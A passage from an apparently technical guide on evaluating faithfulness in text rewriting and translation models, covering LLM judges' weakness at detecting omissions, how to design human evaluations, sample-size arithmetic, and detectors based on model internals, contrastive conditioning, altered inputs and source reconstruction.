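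All 14 models are from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark's website, *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists no score higher than Gemini's. However, two papers from August 2026 found that the weakness persists in other tasks.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion weights found wrong extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A frontier model seemed far more balanced, but on one set of lists it added something to 54% of the complete lists as well as 64% of the incomplete ones. Most of its apparent success therefore came from a tendency to add items, which is why a detection rate for omissions means little without the false-alarm rate.

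Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied medical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They first needed notes in which a known fact was certainly missing. Clinicians' notes couldn't serve as the standard because all 98 that the researchers audited had important differences from their transcripts, with an average of 7 to 11 per note. In one, a tentative remark about a contusion had become a definite diagnosis.

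The researchers therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and made copies of the notes with one fact removed, added or changed. They measured how often a judge scored the altered copy lower than the corrected note, where guessing gives 0.5. Across eight judge designs, this rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or changed facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 for removed facts.

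Rewording the prompt, optimizing it automatically and taking a vote among several verdicts mostly changed how readily the judge flagged notes, not how well it separated good notes from bad. It worked better to have the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note. This replaces an open-ended search for omissions with a yes-or-no question about each fact.

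Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method. The version with separate steps for listing and checking flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones. The version that used a single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. Both missed most omissions, and both failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. Such restatements may be harmless in a long medical record, but they are rare in short rewrites.

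Checking every fact in a long source is expensive. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on clinicians' older summaries to predict which sentences in a patient's record are important enough to include. Their system then checks only whether a new summary covers those sentences. This costs 3 to 13 cents per summary, about a sixth as much as having a judge score every sentence. A rewriting task with one-sentence sources doesn't need the prediction step, because nearly every fact has to stay.

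### How to run a human evaluation

Human judgement is still the standard for evaluating these methods, but a careless human evaluation can miss the same errors, most often because raters give only one overall score. Raters scoring only fluency, for example, would have approved the fluent but unrelated translations that Wang and Sennrich found, and only a separate judgement of meaning revealed the problem.

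Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, point out that errors in older models' output were easier to spot because the output was often nonsensical. Errors in fluent text can look routine. In an audit by Fox and colleagues, two of three commercial products recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. A rater has to compare the note with the transcript to see that no examination took place.

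Raters should therefore score meaning and fluency separately and mark the words that are wrong. FaithBench is a good example of how to mark them. Its 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination, labelled each suspicious passage in a summary, gave a reason and linked the passage to the relevant part of the source if there was one. An annotation tool highlighted source sentences with a similar meaning, which helped when the summary used different words from the source.

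The labels distinguished clear errors from harmless additions and from cases where people might reasonably disagree. Without a label for harmless additions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have looked worse than it was, because a harmless addition was the most serious problem in about 21% of its summaries. To evaluate rewriting, raters would also need to mark words in the source, since omitted content can't be marked in the output.

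Bao and colleagues began with a trial of 30 summaries. They found that the annotators didn't know enough about European sports to judge some passages, and that other passages contradicted themselves. The researchers removed both kinds before the main work. A trial like this takes little time and can prevent much meaningless disagreement.

Every summary had at least two annotators, and most had three. They worked alone, then discussed their differences without having to agree. Before discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was as low as 0 for some of the work. Afterwards it was 0.75 for the clear labels and 0.58 when the disputed cases had their own category. The improvement suggests that even specialists miss errors that they acknowledge once a colleague points them out. But annotators' judgments are no longer independent after discussion, so a study should also report the agreement from before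 it.

Raters also need written rules for grading how serious an error is. In the study of medical notes, two language models graded the importance of details without such rules and had a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Another pair of models reached 0.66 with written rules, although the details they graded were different. Two clinicians used the same rules to grade separate findings. Their grades matched the existing ones in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

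When raters compare two models, they shouldn't know which model wrote which output, and the outputs should appear in random order. Otherwise a developer who expects the new version to be better may rate its outputs more generously.

The number of outputs determines how small a difference the evaluation can detect. If 10 of 100 outputs contain an error, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.059

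or about 6 percentage points either way. Quadrupling the sample to 400 halves the margin. Finding no errors at all in 100 outputs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with 10% errors from one with 5%, a developer needs about 430 outputs from each, if the two sets have different sources.

Using the same sources for both models usually reduces the number of judgements needed, because some sources are harder than others. Even so, the single annotator who compared two DialoGPT versions made only 84 judgements that were not ties. With an equally uneven split, about 190 would have been needed to make chance an unlikely explanation.

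### Which check to use for which loss

No single check covers every loss, so it makes sense to choose by the errors that matter most for the task.

| Loss | Suitable automatic check | Where a person is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | List the facts in the source and check each one against the output | Outputs that passed, because the check misses most omissions |
| Addition | Test each sentence of the output against the source with MiniCheck or a reasoning judge | Additions that are true or that the requested style justifies |
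| Changed name or number | Look up each name and number in the other text | Harmless changes of format, such as "£40" for "40-pound" |
| Changed negation, permission or role | Test whole sentences with an entailment model or a reasoning judge | Sentences with words such as "not", "may", "only" and "unless" |

Question answering is missing from the table because the other checks detect lost meaning at least as well. It could still be useful for a long source if someone writes the questions by hand, since the same questions can test every later version of the model.

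The column about people matters most for omissions. Suppose that 50 of 500 rewrites have lost something, and that a judge performs as well as the single prompt did on medical notes. It would flag about 18 of the 50 and raise 28 false alarms. The other 32 faulty rewrites would be among the 454 that passed. A developer who read only the flagged rewrites would miss them, but a random sample of 100 of those that passed would contain about seven. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors found planted omissions about as often as other errors, so human readers may not share the judges' weakness at detecting omissions.

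## Detection from the model's internal signals and from altered inputs

The checks so far examine a finished output without using the model that generated it. The model's probabilities and internal vectors can provide more evidence, because they depend on how it used the source. A developer can also change the source slightly, run the model again and see whether the output changes to match.

These methods need different levels of access to the model, which *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) calls black-box, gray-box and white-box. Black-box detectors work from generated text, often with extra calls to a model. Gray-box detectors also use token probabilities, which some commercial services return with the text. White-box detectors use signals inside the network, such as attention weights and activations (the values its layers compute). Developers who fine-tune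 BART or T5 themselves can use all of these signals, but users of a hosted model may get only text.

| Method | What it needs from the generating model |
|---|---|
| Change the source and run the model again | Text |
| Reconstruct the source from the output | Text |
| Score the output against shortened sources | Text, if another model supplies the probabilities |
| Compare predictions with and without the source | Token probabilities |
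| Measure source contribution | Attention and activations |

### Predictions with and without the source

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, looked for invented details in the references of WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts about people with short biographies. Filippova trained two models with the same architecture on the same references, but only one of them also received the tables. A reference then gets the score

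hal(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ 1[ŷₜ ≠ yₜ and p(yₜ | prefix) > p(yₜ | x, prefix)]

Here ŷₜ is the token to which the model with the source assigns the highest probability. The score is the share of tokens that this model predicts wrongly and to which the model without the source assigns a higher probability.

Suppose the table gives a person's profession, writer, but no nationality, and the reference says that the person "is a French writer".

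| Token | Probability with the source | Probability without the source |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| a | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| writer | 0.90 | 0.05 |

After "a", the model with the source gives nearly all its probability to "writer", so little is left for a nationality. The other model spreads its probability over many continuations and gives "French" slightly more than the first model does. Only "French" meets both conditions, so the score is 1/4 = 0.25.

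Filippova divided the scores into five bands, added each reference's band to the input during training, and always requested the lowest band when generating text. Human raters judged 66% of the resulting sentences faithful, compared with 51% after ordinary training. The sentences still covered 4.5 table cells on average.

With a simpler score, the share of the reference's words that don't appear in the table, 76% of sentences were faithful, but coverage fell to 4.3 cells. This score also penalizes sound inferences. For example, one reference calls Ozren Nedoklan a footballer and manager. The table doesn't state this, but it follows from his clubs and his years as a manager, and the comparison of two models gave the reference a score of 0. In rewriting, the two-model comparison should likewise tolerate good paraphrases better than word overlap does.

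Developers can't use the formula on outputs unchanged. If a model always picks its most probable token, ŷₜ always equals yₜ and every output scores 0. Dropping the first condition solves this. In the earlier clinic example, the prior gave "must" a probability of 0.5 and "can" 0.2, and the source doubled the odds of "can" against "must". If it also doubled the odds of "can" against every other word, the probability of "must" would fall to 0.42 and that of "can" would rise to 0.33. The model would still write "must", but the fall in its probability would show that the source was evidence against it.

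*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* points out, however, that two predictions can assign identical probabilities to entirely different tokens. A detector that uses only the probabilities can't distinguish uncertainty between "can" and "must" from uncertainty between "people" and "patients". The paper's detector therefore also uses the candidate tokens.

### Total source contribution and its pattern

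A transformer layer computes a token's new vector largely as a sum of parts, one from each token it draws on. ALTI+, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, gives each part a share according to how close it is to the sum:

cⱼ = max(0, ‖v‖ − ‖v − vⱼ‖) / Σₖ max(0, ‖v‖ − ‖v − vₖ‖)

Here v is the sum, vⱼ is the part from token j, and ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If v is (3, 1) and its parts are (2, 1) and (1, 0), then ‖v‖ is 4 and the distances from v to the parts are 1 and 3, so the shares are 3/4 and 1/4.

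ALTI+ follows a token's influence through several layers by multiplying the shares along each path and adding up the products. The sum over all source tokens is the source contribution, a measure similar to the one relevance propagation gives. The method stops before the step that turns the last vector into token probabilities, so it can measure how much the source influenced the prediction after "the clinic", but it can't determine whether the source favoured "can" or "must".

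Ferrando and colleagues made a German-English model hallucinate by inserting an unknown token into the prefix, and the source sentence then contributed less to the output. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) instead altered the source by misspelling words, capitalizing them or inserting a token. They collected 2,200 cases in which an English-Chinese model translated the original acceptably but produced something unrelated after the change. In one case, a few misspellings led the model to translate a sentence about Republicans Abroad as a statement about administrators' right to delete comments.

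In these cases the total source contribution was about 0.1 higher than for the good translations, so not every hallucination has a low total. Two other patterns were more reliable signs. A small share of the source tokens, mostly near the beginning, supplied much of the contribution, and the distribution hardly changed from one output token to the next.

A good translation normally draws on different source words as it proceeds. Suppose three source tokens contribute (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) to one output token and (0.1, 0.6, 0.1) to the next. The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.34. If the second vector is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) instead, the similarity is 0.98, because both output tokens draw mainly on the same source token. Each vector sums to 0.8, so this problem can be detected only by comparing steps.

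Xu and colleagues trained a classifier with fewer than 400 weights on such patterns, using about 1,000 automatically labelled examples from damaged sources. They then tested it on 831 translations of undamaged text that bilingual annotators had labelled. The table gives the AUC, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Detector | German-English, legal texts | English-Chinese, TED talks |
|---|---|---|
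| Source contribution patterns | 91.4% | 96.5% |
| The same patterns from attention weights | 70.1% | 68.6% |
| Sentence-embedding similarity (LASER) | 89.5% | 75.3% |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on artificial errors | 45.6% | 93.3% |
| Translation model's own probability | 37.7% | 49.8% |

Without the measure of how much the pattern changes, the classifier's AUC fell to 76.6% and 80.0%. The large fine-tuned detector, XLM-R, did well on the talks but failed on the legal texts, which differed more from the news data it was trained on.

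These results concern translations that are mostly unrelated to the source. Translations that annotators labelled as incomplete or as having a few wrong phrases counted as non-hallucinations, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier would detect a missing "unless". Hallucinations are also much rarer in normal use. Among 10,000 translated news sentences, only 9 of the classifier's 20 most confident detections were correct. Counting only sentences that LASER also flagged, with stricter thresholds, raised the precision to 89%, but this detected only 9 hallucinations.

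### Internal signals compared with sentence similarity

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) found that low source contribution worked much better as a warning sign. They tested it on 3,415 German-English translations that earlier detection methods had flagged as suspicious and professionals had annotated. Of these, 323 were hallucinations, some of them fully detached from the source.

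The table gives the AUC and the precision at 90% recall. The second figure is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set low enough to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, all | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 83.0% | 13.9% | 93.5% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 84.9% | 12.5% | 98.7% | 67.4% |
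| Quality estimation (COMET-QE) | 70.2% | 14.2% | 66.1% | 6.0% |
| Embedding similarity (LASER) | 79.4% | 14.4% | 91.2% | 20.8% |
| Embedding similarity (LaBSE) | 91.7% | 25.9% | 98.5% | 70.3% |
| Entailment in both directions | 90.9% | 24.1% | 98.7% | 60.4% |

ALTI+ detected fully detached translations about as well as the best external model, but it was much worse than LaBSE at detecting hallucinations in general. To catch 90% of all hallucinations, someone would have to read about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations with ALTI+, or about 1,100 with LaBSE. Dale and colleagues suggest that ALTI+ misses partial hallucinations because it averages the source contribution over all output tokens, so a few invented words have little effect on the average.

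Sentence similarity may be less useful for rewriting, where copying the input also scores well. LaBSE missed most of the smaller translation errors. The entailment model flagged many translations with missing content, as expected, because the test runs in both directions.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other about low source contribution, because Xu and colleagues tested total source contribution only on damaged sources and used relevance propagation instead of ALTI+. The studies also differ on the model's own probability, which had an AUC of 83.0% in one and 37.7% in the other. Xu and colleagues found that this probability was sometimes low for faithful translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made of common words, which may matter more in legal texts than in news.

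*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) annotated translations in 18 directions and found that conclusions from a single language pair largely did not hold. Someone who fine-tunes a rewriting model should therefore check any of these signals on that model's own outputs. *OTTAWA* (2024) describes the *HalOmi* dataset as having 2,865 examples, with separate labels for the severity of hallucinations and omissions.

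### Detectors for large language models

Zaranis and colleagues report that low source contribution detected fully detached translations with an AUC of 97.3% for Tower from German to English and 88.7% for Tower from English to Russian, but only 52.3% for Llama-2 from English to Russian. Another language model supplied the hallucination labels, and Tower's errors were mostly the copied examples mentioned earlier.

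Several newer detectors use attention. *AggTruth* (2025) sums the attention from generated tokens to the supplied passage and gives these sums to a classifier. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) treats the tokens as a network connected by attention. On summaries and document-based answers, this method detected unsupported tokens better than simpler attention features and activation-based classifiers. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) also reports that simple attention properties aren't enough. Attention behaved differently across models, but poor sharing of context between tokens correlated with hallucination in every model tested.

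Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, link hallucinations to tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention, which they interpret as a shift from using the whole input to relying on the prior. The pattern resembles the concentration on a few source tokens in Xu and colleagues' translation model, although the two measurements differ.

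A detector can also use a second model to read the text. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, fed generated text to an observer model and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the observer's activations. The probe beat other detectors by 5 to 27 points. Changing activations along the probe's direction also changed how often a model hallucinated, which suggests that the direction is not merely correlated with hallucination. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, use a similar setup to mark where an unsupported passage begins and continues.

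An observer removes the need for access to the generating model, so these methods could work with a hosted model, but the probe still has to suit the new texts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns of this problem in its title, which is a good reason to test a probe trained on questions and answers before applying it to clinic notices.

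### Scoring the output against shortened sources

Source contribution gives little help in finding which content is missing. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, look for it with contrastive conditioning. They delete one part of the source at a time and recompute the average log-probability of the tokens in the unchanged output. If this score rises, the output probably doesn't express the deleted part. In one of their examples, a German translation leaves out "after landing", and it becomes more probable when those words are deleted from the English source.

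For example, suppose the output for the clinic notice is "After 4 p.m. the clinic can turn away people without an appointment." Given the full notice, a full stop after "appointment" might have a probability of only 0.1, because the condition about the nurse should follow. If that condition is deleted from the notice, the probability might be 0.8. If the output has 14 tokens and nothing else changes, the score rises by ln(0.8 / 0.1) / 14 = 0.15. Deleting "after 4 p.m." from the notice should lower the score, because the output mentions a time that the source no longer gives.

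To find additions, the method uses a model for the reverse direction to score the source given shortened versions of the output.

Vamvas and Sennrich used mBART50, a ready-made translation model related to BART, and tested the method on translations in which people had labelled the errors. Precision here is the share of flagged segments in which a person had marked the same kind of error, and recall is the share of marked segments that the method flagged.

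| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions, English-German | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Omissions, Chinese-English | 25.8% | 62.0% |
| Additions, English-German | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| Additions, Chinese-English | 1.7% | 40.6% |

A detector trained on artificial errors flagged omissions with higher precision than contrastive conditioning but found fewer than 10% of them. The precision of contrastive conditioning may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because the method also found errors that all three original annotators had missed. Its precision on additions is too low to be useful.

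The method deletes only complete phrases that contain a word such as a noun, main verb, adjective, number or adverb. It can delete the condition with "unless", but it probably skips a lone "not" or "may", because parsers usually label these words as a particle and an auxiliary. A developer could add such words to the list.

Letting the fine-tuned model score its own output would also be risky. If it learned from its reference texts to drop conditions, it would give the shortened output a high probability even when the input is the full notice, so deleting the condition from the input would barely change the score. A separate paraphrase model would be safer, although Vamvas and Sennrich tested the method only on translation.

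### Changing a detail in the source

Another test changes an important detail in the input and checks whether the output changes to match. If "4 p.m." in the clinic's notice becomes "7 p.m." and the output still contains "4 p.m.", the model probably took the time from its training data instead of the notice. If neither output mentions a time, the error is an omission.

*Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) describes PatInv, a related software engineering test for translation systems, based on the rule that sentences with different meanings should have different translations. PatInv replaces a word with one of different meaning, or deletes a word or phrase, and reports an error if the translation stays the same. Starting from 200 English sentences translated into Hindi and Chinese, it found 308 faulty translations by Google Translate and 223 by Bing.

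PatInv decides by simple string comparison, as *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) notes. This is too lenient for a rewriting model. A model that consistently turned Republicans into Democrats and Democrats into Republicans would pass, because its output changes whenever the party does. An output could also keep the wrong time and change an unrelated word. The developer should therefore specify what has to change:

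| Change in the notice | Required change in the output |
|---|---|
| "4 p.m." to "7 p.m." | The new time replaces the old one |
| "may refuse" to "must refuse" | Permission becomes duty |
| "may refuse" to "may not refuse" | Permission becomes prohibition |
| "a nurse" to "a doctor" | The condition names a doctor |

Changing one detail of the source has a known correct result, unlike shuffling its words, so the test needs no new reference. A program can easily check changes to names and times, but checking changes of permission requires an entailment model or a person.

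The nationality experiment with BART, which swapped names, was a test of this kind, and recent models still fail similar ones. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), researchers replaced key names in passages with others of the same type, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy in answering from the passages fell from 71% to 56%. They also trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a statement contradicts the model's stored knowledge. A developer could use such a probe to choose which details to change, since a model is most likely to overwrite details that contradict its stored knowledge.

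### Reconstructing the source

If an output keeps all the content of its source, a second model should be able to recover that content from the output. This model can generate a full reconstruction or just compute the probability of the original source given the output. *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (Yee, Ng and colleagues, 2019) combined this probability with the usual translation probability and a language model to choose among 50 candidate translations. For German to English, BLEU rose from 36.0 without the reverse model to 37.7 with it. The paper did not count omissions, but a candidate that drops the nurse should score poorly, because a reverse model is unlikely to produce "unless a nurse has already seen them" from it.

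Researchers can check a translation by translating it back and comparing the result with the source. *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) compares the two by embedding similarity, which allows for different wording but may miss a changed number. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) also uses round-trip translation.

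A reconstruction can also hide a loss. If nearly every notice in the training set mentions 4 p.m., the second model can restore the time even when the output omits it. When the task is to remove content, such as an insult, a reconstruction that recovers it suggests that the rewrite failed.

### Why copies pass

A model that copies its source unchanged passes both the altered-input test and the reconstruction test, even if its task was to rewrite the source in a different style. For example, if the source is "The clinic did not refund the 40-pound deposit" and the developer changes 40 to 50 or removes "not", the copy changes in the same way. A second model can also reconstruct the source perfectly from the copy, because the two are identical.

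An output that copies the source should also pass the other methods in this section. Contrastive conditioning deletes parts of the source in turn to find any that the output omits, and a copy omits none. A model that copies from left to right also draws on a different source token at each step. When Xu and colleagues collected hallucinations, they had to screen out copies separately by rejecting outputs that overlapped too much with the damaged source. As with similarity scores, a developer therefore needs a separate check on the style.

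### Evidence from small datasets

Reconstruction has the most direct evidence from models fine-tuned on few examples. Heidari and colleagues used it to filter generated weather answers. Bakshi, Batra and colleagues (2021) also tested it in *Structure-to-Text Generation with Self-Training, Acceptability Classifiers and Context-Conditioning*. They fine-tuned the large version of BART on 500 examples and had it describe unlabelled records. They kept the outputs from which a second BART model reconstructed the record exactly, added these to the training data and trained again. The table shows the share of validation outputs that allowed an exact reconstruction.

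| | 500 examples | After one round | After two rounds | Full dataset, no extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions | 67.9% | 81.6% | 83.8% | 89.2% |
| Database facts | 54.4% | 65.9% | 52.6% | 85.2% |
| Booking dialogues | 53.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% | 64.0% |

The first round helped on all three tasks, while BLEU hardly changed. However, the method selects outputs that are easy to reconstruct, so we would expect some gain in this score even if the meaning didn't improve. The model that computed the score was also trained on the full dataset, which someone with only 500 examples doesn't have.

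Bakshi and colleagues read pairs of outputs where only one reconstruction matched the original record, and found that both outputs were usually good. In the restaurant data, "5 out of 5" and "high" are interchangeable ratings, so the second model had to guess which one the record used. Where the meaning did differ, the model with the extra rounds was generally better. Exact matching is therefore too strict, and it would be stricter still for free text, where many sources could lead to the same plain sentence.

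There is weaker evidence that the other methods work for pretrained models fine-tuned on small datasets. Filippova trained models from scratch on the full WikiBio collection. Xu and Dale each obtained their source-contribution results from translation systems trained on millions of sentence pairs, and Vamvas and Sennrich scored the outputs of fully trained translation systems. The detectors from 2025 and 2026 were developed for large language models, mostly to check answers and summaries based on supplied documents.

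Changing a detail in the input is probably the easiest method to adopt for a small rewriting model, because it needs no trained detector or labelled outputs. A developer could make four versions of each of 50 held-out notices, each with one detail changed, and check the 200 new outputs in an afternoon.
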